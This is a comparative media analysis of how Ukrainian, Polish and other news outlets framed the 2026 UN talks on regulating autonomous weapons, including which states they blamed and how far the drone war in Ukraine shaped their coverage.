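Asharq Al-Awsat illustrated the Reuters report of 5 September with a Reuters photograph of smoke over Kyiv during a Russian drone strike on 27 August, nine days before the agreement. The page doesn't show whether Reuters sent the picture with the article or the newspaper chose it from the agency's archive. The caption doesn't suggest that the drones had selected their own targets, but readers could easily infer this because "autonomous weapons" appears in the headline directly above the picture.

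Outlets ran AFP's text with different pictures. The Express Tribune showed the Dutch minister's announcement, and Arab News showed a portrait of the campaigner van Rooijen. The Kenyan site Citizen Digital showed the UN headquarters in New York, although the talks took place in Geneva. Asharq Al-Awsat, which is Saudi-owned like Arab News, used a Reuters text and showed a city under attack. Only the Reuters text mentioned Ukraine, which probably explains the two newspapers' choice of pictures better than the countries where they are read.

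On other sites, links and headlines about the war in Ukraine appeared next to the story. ynet inserted a link to an article about OpenAI's plan to protect Ukraine from Russian cyberattacks. The Express Tribune's page showed AFP's report from Geneva near a headline about Putin's talks in Moscow with the American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, which were about the war.

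## The November conference as a second test

The Review Conference agreed shortly after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, ten hours past the deadline, that states would spend two years working out an international instrument on autonomous weapons. It left open whether the instrument would be binding. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported for Reuters that around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon. The US, Russia and Israel were among the states that opposed such rules.

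Much of the argument on the last night was about wording. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and states had settled on "elaborate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026) identified Russia as the country that refused "negotiate". Løvold works for Lex International and campaigns for a treaty, so he is not a neutral witness, but Reuters also reported that Russian opposition had weakened the outcome. An instrument that states "elaborate" can end up as guidelines, and making it a binding protocol would require another decision by consensus.

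The final version mentions an instrument, so it is still firmer than the draft Reuters had seen on Friday evening. That draft only asked states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). A diplomat from a country that favours new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

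As in September, newsrooms could report the outcome as either an agreement or a defeat. This time, the first Reuters report included both framings, so editors who chose one also had the other available.

### How the states lined up

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol within a year, according to the Russian daily Kommersant in *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* (2026). Several dozen other countries broadly supported strict regulation. The US had proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines. The UK, Germany and France wanted to open negotiations without deciding in advance whether the result would be binding. The final compromise is closest to the position of these three, except that it omits the word "negotiate".

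Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted governments ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. That is a narrower question than whether they wanted binding rules, so the figure of 100 doesn't mean that 30 states had changed their minds since September.

Russia was also the most visible obstacle throughout the week. On Monday it blocked adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). On Friday it repeatedly raised objections and proposed minor amendments, and its procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Reuters. American delegates joined the Russians in a huddle around Thöni as the deadline approached, but the reports from Geneva do not describe the US as obstructing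 the procedure.

A journalist who asked which countries opposed binding rules would therefore name at least three, while one who asked which country was holding up the conference would name Russia. Most of the differences between the November headlines come from which of these questions the journalist asked.

### UNN: from two countries to three

UNN prepared its preview before the delegates met. The picture's file name contains a time stamp equivalent to 08:28 in Kyiv, or 07:28 in Geneva, on 16 November. The headline of *США і рф можуть заблокувати переговори про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026) attributes to "media" the claim that the US and Russia may block talks on limiting autonomous weapons. The summary adds Israel as a third opponent of mandatory rules. UNN again capitalised the abbreviation for the United States but not the one for Russia.

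The agency filed the preview under "War in Ukraine", although neither the headline nor the summary mentions the war. It filed its report on the result, *США, росія та Ізраїль заблокували обмеження "роботів-убивць" на конференції ООН* (2026), under "Politics", though its menu also offers "World" and "Technology". Nothing that happened in Geneva that week made the subject less relevant to the war, so the change was an editorial choice, or perhaps just the habit of whoever was on duty. It suggests that UNN had no settled view on whether the story was war news.

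The second headline says that the US, Russia and Israel "blocked restrictions on 'killer robots'". Israel had not changed its position since September, so its addition probably reflects a change of source. The Washington Post's story had been about two delegations, whereas Reuters listed three opponents in both of its reports from the end of the conference. UNN's other details, the 100 states and the year 2028, are also in the Reuters report. But Reuters wrote of countries "like" these three, while the headline presents them as a complete list. Kommersant was more careful, adding "a number of other countries" in its summary.

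The phrase "blocked restrictions" repeats UNN's September mistake of treating a draft as rules already in force. In November, states were considering only a proposal to negotiate restrictions. The summary adds that states failed to agree and that discussions will continue until 2028. States did fail to agree on binding limits, but they also adopted a mandate to produce an instrument, which goes further than continuing discussions. Readers of UNN's headline and summary would not know about this agreement.

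The business site Mind.ua made a similar choice, and its source is certain. InternetUA reposted its report on the afternoon of 22 November as *США, росія й Ізраїль виступили проти переговорів про обмеження розвитку «роботів-убивць»* (2026). The article credits and links to the Reuters story headlined "States agree to UN talks", but in its own headline the US, Russia and Israel "opposed talks". The first paragraph more accurately describes the three countries as opposing the drafting of legally binding rules.

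Other newsrooms kept the more positive emphasis. Luxembourg's Chronicle.lu and the Italian magazine Internazionale both ran Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) under the agency's headline, and Internazionale added a machine translation. The Dutch site Nieuws.nl announced that countries would work on rules. However, these outlets were mostly reprinting agency copy, so their editors had less reason to rethink the headline than if they had rewritten the story.

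Outlets outside Ukraine also emphasized blocking. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), by a contributor from a Brussels law faculty, goes on in its headline to blame American and Russian opposition. Kommersant's headline accuses the same three countries as UNN's of opposing a ban, and lists Russia first.

Mind.ua made one change that probably reflects its readership. Reuters had written of alarm over autonomous weapons in conflicts "including in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East". Mind.ua cut Sudan and the Middle East, leaving Ukraine as the only example. This gave the story a more domestic focus without adding any facts about Ukraine. The article does not include any Ukrainian official's opinion or the Ukrainian delegation's position on binding rules.

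### Spider's Web: "powers" and their different positions

At 06:00 on 17 November, Spider's Web published a preview by Marcin Kusz, *Maszyna sama zdecyduje, kogo zabić. Mocarstwa nie chcą zakazu przerażającej broni* (2026). The headline translates as "A machine will decide by itself whom to kill. Powers don't want a ban on a terrifying weapon". Like Maciej Gajewski's September headline, it has a short sentence about machines and death followed by one about unnamed countries. Both articles are in the military section. Since they have different authors and cover different events, the shared form is very likely house style.

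In the headline, "powers" has replaced "two countries", and the rest of the world no longer appears. Kusz also distinguishes more clearly between the two countries. He explains that the US considers existing humanitarian law sufficient and has proposed the five years of talks on guidelines instead. Russia had not published a detailed position before the conference but had opposed binding limits in the past. Israel had similar reservations. Kusz also includes the British, German and French proposal, which shows that some governments stood between the two camps.

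Events explain some of this detail. In September, writers had a finished text and an account of who had cut it, while before the November conference they had competing government proposals to compare. But Kusz still chose to compare them, whereas UNN, which had the same opportunity a day earlier, named the US and Russia together in one headline as possible blockers.

Kusz links to Gajewski's article and describes it as covering a dispute "between the US, Russia and the other states". This keeps the two camps but drops the dramatic *kontra*. He also writes that both powers "contributed to" weakening the September document, whereas Gajewski wrote that they weakened it "jointly". Kusz's wording fits the diplomatic record better because it allows for other objectors and does not imply that the two powers planned it together.

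He also explains the consensus rule, which Focus, Glavcom and NV had left out in September. This gives readers a second cause besides the conduct of the powers. He warns that an autonomous drone does not necessarily kill on its own, and distinguishes weapons that choose their own targets from drones that only hold a course or follow an object someone has already selected. None of Gajewski's three examples chose its own targets.

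The headline is less careful than the article, in which Kusz writes that the conference would not necessarily lead to a ban because states first had to decide whether to negotiate. Thöni later said that the coming talks should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it allows with limits.

The keywords Spider's Web used look like poor evidence of framing. It tagged its September article with the US but not Russia, and its November article with Russia but not the US, even though the November summary names both countries and the American proposal takes up more of the text.

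### Euronews: Russia alone

Only one of the Polish-language reports blamed a single country. Euronews' *Rosja blokuje w ONZ rozmowy o regulacji autonomicznych „robotów zabójców”* (2026) ("Russia is blocking UN talks on regulating autonomous 'killer robots'") appeared on the afternoon of 20 November. The article is a translation, so its headline is weak evidence of Polish views of Russia. The English version, *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026), by the same author, Simon Ormiston, went online 74 seconds earlier, and the site links to versions in 13 languages.

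The Polish verb, "blocks", is harsher than the English "stalls" because it means stopping the talks rather than delaying them. The change was not specific to Polish either, since the German headline, *Russland blockiert bei UN Regeln für KI-„Killerroboter“ kurz vor Frist* (2026), and the French one, *La Russie bloque à l’ONU l’ouverture de négociations sur les armes autonomes* (2026), also made it.

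The article focuses on Russia mainly because of its timing. Euronews published it about two hours before the official deadline, when there was no outcome to describe and the latest news was Russia's conduct over the agenda and the final report. According to Mind.ua, which cites Euronews, Russia had objected to the participation of observers, including the EU and civil society groups, and pushed delegates into informal discussions. On Thursday it repeatedly demanded changes to parts of the report unrelated to the main questions.

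Four days earlier, on the opening day, Euronews had named no country. The headline of *Państwa na konferencji ONZ zdecydują o przyszłości zabójczych robotów* (2026) says that states will decide the future of killer robots, and the summary cites appeals by the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo XIV. Both articles ran in the technology section. The keywords of the second include "war crimes", "Russia", "drones" and "United States", but not "Ukraine".

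Blaming Russia alone describes the procedure fairly but is misleading about why there is no treaty mandate. Under the consensus rule, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another objects. The US opposed binding rules, so it benefited when Russia rejected the word "negotiate", whether or not the US would have rejected it too. Løvold seems to have had the same difficulty in assigning blame. His headline blames both countries, but the web address of his article names only Russia ("russia blocks legal rules on ai weapons").

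| Report | Section | Countries blamed in the headline | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNN, 27 September | Main news feed | US, "russia" | Loosened the rules |
| UNN, 16 November | War in Ukraine | US, Russia (lower-case abbreviation) | May block talks |
| UNN, 22 November | Politics | US, "russia", Israel | Blocked restrictions |
| Spider's Web, 27 September | Military technology | "Two countries" | Stand against the rest of the world |
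| Spider's Web, 17 November | Military technology | "Powers" | Do not want a ban |
| Euronews in Polish, 16 November | Technology | None | None |
| Euronews in Polish, 20 November | Technology | Russia | Is blocking talks |

The date of UNN's last report is an estimate from its picture, which has a time stamp of 00:46 in Kyiv.

### Who was quoted, and who did not return to the story

The September coverage relied almost entirely on the Post's anonymous sources. In November, agency reporters were in Geneva, the conference president spoke on the record, and the result was public. Ukrainian newsrooms could therefore be less tentative, and UNN and Mind.ua both reported the result in headlines without "may" or "media".

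AFP quoted two campaigners whose remarks had also appeared in the September coverage, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch and Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots. Mind.ua used van Rooijen's warning that delaying a binding instrument endangers civilians and humanity and, following Reuters, wrote that she had said it on the sidelines. Løvold links the same sentence to a Stop Killer Robots press release. She may also have said it aloud, but it appeared in so many reports partly because of the campaign's work with the press.

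The other main source in Mind.ua's article was António Guterres, who had sent the conference a video message. He urged states to negotiate a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). His appeal added a proposed remedy to the November coverage, which Focus and UNN had not offered in September. Mind.ua's article includes no explanation of the objections from American, Russian or Israeli officials. *The United Nations aims to curb ‘killer robots’* (Mathis, 2026), an American explainer, does explain Washington's position, saying that officials are thinking about a possible major conflict with China and do not want to limit their ability to fight.

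A general search in Ukrainian for reports on the conference's result found nothing by Focus or Glavcom, but it did not cover either site's archive, so they may have published something. If they did drop the story, the reason may be that the conference produced a compromise over a verb, which is harder to turn into a headline than a list of deleted safeguards. That seems more likely than indifference to the war.

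## How far the drone war explains the emphasis

The hypothesis is that Ukrainian and Polish outlets stressed the removal of human review, and the danger of machines choosing whom to kill, because drones and AI targeting are part of a war at home or next door. If it is right, their reports should differ from the Washington Post's article and from retellings in countries at peace. The differences should also relate to the war, such as a Ukrainian example or placement in the military section.

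The war may also have affected whether editors ran the story at all. It is unclear from the reports whether it did, because newsrooms in Germany, China and India also ran the story, and there is no record of the editors who did not run it.

### The war as these newsrooms knew it

Drones caused roughly 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties in the spring of 2025, according to *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an essay by a reporter who had spent time with Ukrainian drone units. That share may have changed since. People still authorised the strikes, and neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI-guided drones at scale in early June 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* (2025).

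The main military reason for adding AI is that pilots lose contact with their drones. Jamming can cut the radio link, and at long range the target lies beyond the radio horizon. Software that recognises the target through the drone's own camera can finish the attack without a link. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, this final stage of an attack was the only one in which machine vision was used at scale by August 2026. An operator chose the target, and the software then locked onto it.

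The Ukrainian government was buying more of this equipment when the Geneva story broke. On 9 September, four days after the agreement, Shpodareva (2026) reported in *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі*, on the news site Holovne v Ukraini, that the defence ministry and Brave1, a defence innovation cluster, had tested guidance modules against moving ground targets. Modules from six of the seven manufacturers passed, and the ministry recommended them for purchase. The headline, "AI drones find and destroy targets themselves" in English, probably overstates the drones' independence, since such modules usually take over after a person has picked the target.

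Other uses of AI attract less attention. In UNN's *AI in modern weapons*, an interview from around October 2025, Ruslan Prylypko of the Ukrainian organisation Aerorozvidka puts target recognition in video first, because the war produces more footage than people can watch. He also describes software that navigates without GPS by comparing a map with the ground below. UNITED24 Media's *AI Arms Race* adds Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines data from drones, satellites and ground sensors, and Sky Sentinel, a turret that detects, tracks and fires at Russian drones by itself. Its Russian examples include the V2U, which uses computer vision to navigate and identify targets, and the Lancet-3, whose autonomous guidance has reportedly been unreliable. UNITED24 Media is a state-backed Ukrainian outlet, so its praise for Ukrainian systems should be treated with some caution.

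Ground robots depend even more on people. Farrell (2026) writes in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* that they are almost never autonomous and that operators usually pilot them over Starlink.

### Two reported attacks without an operator

The reported test of ten Ukrainian drones around mid-2024 became public on 10 June 2026, when New Scientist published an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He said the drones had no video link and would attack whatever they found. By his account, people then inspected the area with other drones and saw that the swarm had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* notes that his statements are the only evidence. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones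 Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

Ukrainian retellings made the story less clear. Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, an analysis published on 24 June, dates the test to "about two years ago" but also to the Ukrainian counteroffensive of 2023. There, the military expert Roman Svitan says that "Terminator", the name attached to the drones, is software that switches on when a drone loses contact. That fits poorly with Kokhanovskyy's description of drones that never had a connection. The article also says that such technology is not yet in wide use.

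The evidence for a Russian attack is stronger, although it comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts. On 6 July, drones struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. According to Meduza, the drones had cameras but no antennas linking them to an operator, and about six flew together without transmitting radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, with unencrypted code that showed what the software was trained to recognise. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in the wreckage of two drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

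The drone may not have chosen its target entirely by itself. Investigators believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, and the software then picks the exact point to hit, such as a propane tank. The chair's definition in Geneva depends on whether people picked the target, and arguably they did, since they chose the petrol station and the software chose only where to hit it.

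### Kyiv's rules on human decisions

UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. In the same article, it reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Both can be true if the ministry's rule is internal, but outsiders would then find it hard to know how widely the rule applies.

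Small Wars Journal reports instead that Ukraine prohibits AI itself during the final stage of interception. This probably misreports the verification rule. Such a ban would rule out much of the machine vision already in use, and the ministry is unlikely to have recommended six more manufacturers of guidance modules if it were in force.

Earlier descriptions of Ukrainian policy were blunter. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in early 2025 that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI, only a white paper without legal force. In her view, efficiency in killing Russians came before ethical questions. AI Frontiers, which quotes her, also reports that Ukraine abstained in a December 2024 UN General Assembly vote on a resolution about autonomous weapons. The United States was among the 166 states in favour, and Russia was one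 of three against. By September 2026, however, Ukraine was defending the draft text in Geneva.

Ukraine was also running tests in Russian-occupied Crimea of AI that selects targets independently, according to a statement by Mykhailo Fedorov reported by Meduza. Fedorov was defence minister until President Zelensky dismissed him in July 2026. Either the ministry's prohibition exempts tests or it is looser than UNITED24 Media's summary suggests. No deaths from the Crimean tests have been reported.

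Some critics doubt that a human check achieves much. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. He also thinks a country facing an existential threat will use whatever it has.

### How Ukrainian media described Ukraine's own weapons

In June, several Ukrainian outlets treated Kokhanovskyy's account as good news. The headline of Shpodareva's *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (2026) says that Ukrainian AI drones had for the first time "eliminated occupiers" by themselves, but its summary says only that they may have done so. Syzov's *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (2026), on the technology site InternetUA, credits a Ukrainian drone with deciding on its own to attack. It calls the town of Chasiv Yar "Hodyn Yar", a mistake that automatic translation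 from Russian would produce because *часов* also means "of hours". Like the Geneva reports three months later, the article was a quick retelling of a foreign story.

Komersant Ukrainian (not the Russian daily Kommersant) went further and asked Ukrainians for comment. A serviceman with the call sign "Sheikh" said the drones confirmed that Ukraine was among the world leaders in unmanned technology, and the outlet said in a subheading that technology was cancelling out Russia's advantage in manpower. Only the aviation expert Konstantin Kryvolap expressed a reservation, conceding that giving AI the authority to use force would make little sense in peacetime.

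Prylypko had also put off the ethical question. He told UNN that efficiency matters most when survival is at stake, and that the debate about autonomy would probably return after victory. But he called the technology still quite raw. He warned that badly trained models misidentify objects, that the enemy can fool them with camouflage, and that people stop checking a system once it usually works.

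The vocabulary changed in August, when the autonomous drone was Russian. ZN.UA's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* (2026) calls it a "killer drone", and the news site Gordon used a quotation about "killer robots" as the headline of its report, *Роботи-вбивці літатимуть у небі* (Achkasova, 2026). "Terminator" had been the name of a Ukrainian capability in June, but in August a Ukrainian commander quoted by Semafor warned that everyone would soon be living in a Terminator film.

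Loyalty to one's own army explains part of this contrast, but the events also differed. The Ukrainian drones had reportedly killed soldiers at the front, while the Russian one killed civilians at a petrol station. The tag "strike on civilians" on Katola's (2026) report for Euromaidan Press, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, was therefore a plain description. A fair test for double standards would require a case in which a Ukrainian autonomous drone killed civilians, and none has been reported.

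Ukrainian journalism also included criticism. In August, five weeks before the Post's story, UNITED24 Media published its long feature on whether Ukraine should have to justify its battlefield AI. It quoted Hoskins and a lawyer from the International Committee of the Red Cross. The feature appeared in English and Spanish, though, so it was mainly for readers abroad.

### Traces of the war in the Geneva coverage

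Focus provides some of the best evidence for the hypothesis. Its editors filed the Geneva story under military news, although the site's menu also includes "World", "Politics" and "Digital", and they added a link about Russia's use of AI at the front. By comparison, the Chinese military's news site ran Xinhua's report under current affairs, although its menu has sections for weapons and foreign armies. UNN filed its November preview under "War in Ukraine", which is even clearer evidence.

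Outlets' additions to the text are stronger evidence than labels. Viktoriia Litvinova at Glavcom wrote that both sides in Ukraine increasingly rely on autonomous systems, and Maciej Gajewski at Spider's Web cited the war as proof that AI weapons are already a reality. Polityka also mentioned the war, as expected in a war diary. Excluding UNN, for which only the headline and summary count, three of the eight Ukrainian and Polish retellings from September discuss the war in their own text, compared with none of the five full retellings from Russia, Israel, China and India.

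That difference is suggestive but small. If the three mentions were distributed at random among the 13 texts, all three would be in Ukrainian or Polish texts about one time in five. Two of the five comparison texts also come from the Russian government's newspaper, so a newsroom in a country at war can evidently retell the story without mentioning that war.

The sections where outlets filed the story are also evidence against the hypothesis. ZN.UA put the Zaporizhzhia drone under "War" in August, so its editors knew from their own coverage that autonomous weapons were killing Ukrainians, but they put the Geneva talks under technology in September. Glavcom also filed the story under technology, NV tagged it "World", and UNN moved it to "Politics" within a week of calling it war news. Five newsrooms in the same war made different choices, so the war alone cannot explain any one of them.

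Polish coverage varied in the same way. The war was equally close to all three outlets, but Gajewski gave it a paragraph in Spider's Web, Petryszyn left it out in gram.pl, and Polityka made it the main focus of its page. The kind of publication is a better predictor of the war's prominence than the country is.

Xinhua also carried the warning about civilians and credited it to the Post, so the warning's appearance in Ukrainian coverage need not reflect the country's experience of bombardment. Only UNN's mention of mistaken attacks seems to be local. Prylypko had warned the agency's readers about recognition errors a year earlier, and an agency that covers drones every day may think of such errors sooner. But any careful editor could have worked out that removing a human check makes mistakes more likely.

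On this evidence, the war explains several additions and probably some of the section choices, but much less of the reports' main emphasis, which was on the US and Russia removing a human check.

### Rival explanations

Each of the other explanations also predicts something about the reports.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the Ukrainian and Polish reports show |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the Post | The same culprits, deletions, warning and gaps as in other countries | A close match, apart from the additions about Ukraine |
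| Competition for clicks | Headlines more alarming than the articles below them, whatever the country | A good match for Spider's Web, Focus and gram.pl |
| Hostility to Russia | Russia named first or alone, with Russian attacks as proof | The US first in most headlines; the Zaporizhzhia deaths only as a link |
| Distrust of Washington | The US singled out, with suspicion of a deal at Ukraine's expense | Shared blame and no mention of such a deal |

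The outlets' reliance on the Post explains their emphasis best. IANS in India blamed the same two countries and reported the same three deletions, even though there was no war nearby. This explanation fails only where writers added something to the Post's account, as Litvinova and Gajewski did.

Competition for clicks is harder to separate from the war, because either could produce frightening headlines. But a newsroom drawing on the war would have reason to frighten readers with something specific, such as a Russian drone over a Ukrainian city. The headlines mention only unnamed machines and victims, which work equally well on a video game site. Israel's army also uses AI to find targets, but ynet led with the pairing of Washington and Moscow.

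There was hostility to Russia in Ukrainian newsrooms, as UNN's lower-case spelling of the country's name shows, but it had little effect on coverage of the Geneva talks. Russia had helped to delete a human check from the draft rules two months after one of its drones had reportedly killed three people without one. This was an ideal argument against Moscow, but Focus, Glavcom and NV did not make it. The nearest thing to open hostility was UNIAN's headline about sabotage.

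Distrust of Washington is a plausible explanation because Ukrainian media were closely watching relations between Trump and Putin. On the morning UNN published its November preview, its news feed also included China's confirmation that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping would meet on 19 November, in the middle of the Geneva conference. Readers may well have connected the two stories, but UNN's headline and summary do not. Glavcom's background on Trump and the Pentagon comes closest to suspicion of Washington, but Xinhua took much of the same Pentagon material from the Post.

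These explanations can all be partly true. An editor might pick the story because of the war, copy its contents from the Post and write the headline for clicks. The published article would then show little sign of why the editor picked it, so the evidence can put an upper limit on how much the war influenced the wording, but not on how much it influenced the choice of subject.

### A target and a developer

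Ukraine has conflicting interests in strict rules on autonomous weapons. A requirement for human review might protect its civilians from Russian drones if Russia obeyed it. But Ukraine's army is smaller than Russia's and loses radio links to jamming, and the same requirement would restrict the drones meant to make up for both. Human review is also hardest when the operator can no longer see the target, as in the situation Svitan describes.

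Ukrainian soldiers disagree about how much human control weapons need. Danilo, who serves in a territorial defence brigade, told AI Frontiers that a person must take part in every process. Illia of the National Guard praised automated guidance as "awesome" but had seen it lock onto targets whether or not they were civilian vehicles.

The Geneva reports in Focus, Glavcom and NV mentioned none of this, apart from Litvinova's sentence about both sides. The material was easy to find. On the afternoon of 26 September, less than five hours before Focus published, Farrell reported in the Kyiv Independent that Fedorov had launched an "Army of Robots". According to Ukrainian media, Fedorov wanted a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months and robots to take a position without infantry within a year. An American profile by Kramer in *Enter the killer robots* had already presented him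 as a leading figure in a worldwide race for such weapons.

Reliance on the Post is the more likely reason for the silence, as it is for the Chinese and Israeli outlets that left out their own governments. Censorship or embarrassment is unlikely, because Ukrainian outlets had advertised the country's autonomous drones in June and the defence ministry was publicising its tests in September.

Still, the omission mattered more to Ukrainian readers than to readers elsewhere, because their army was already testing such weapons in combat. A reporter in Kyiv could have compared the deleted provisions with the Ukrainian defence ministry's rule on verifying targets, as Xinhua did with the Pentagon's directive. If UNITED24 Media describes the Ukrainian rule correctly, Ukraine requires its own forces, at least on paper, to carry out much the same human check that the United States and Russia had removed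 from the UN text.
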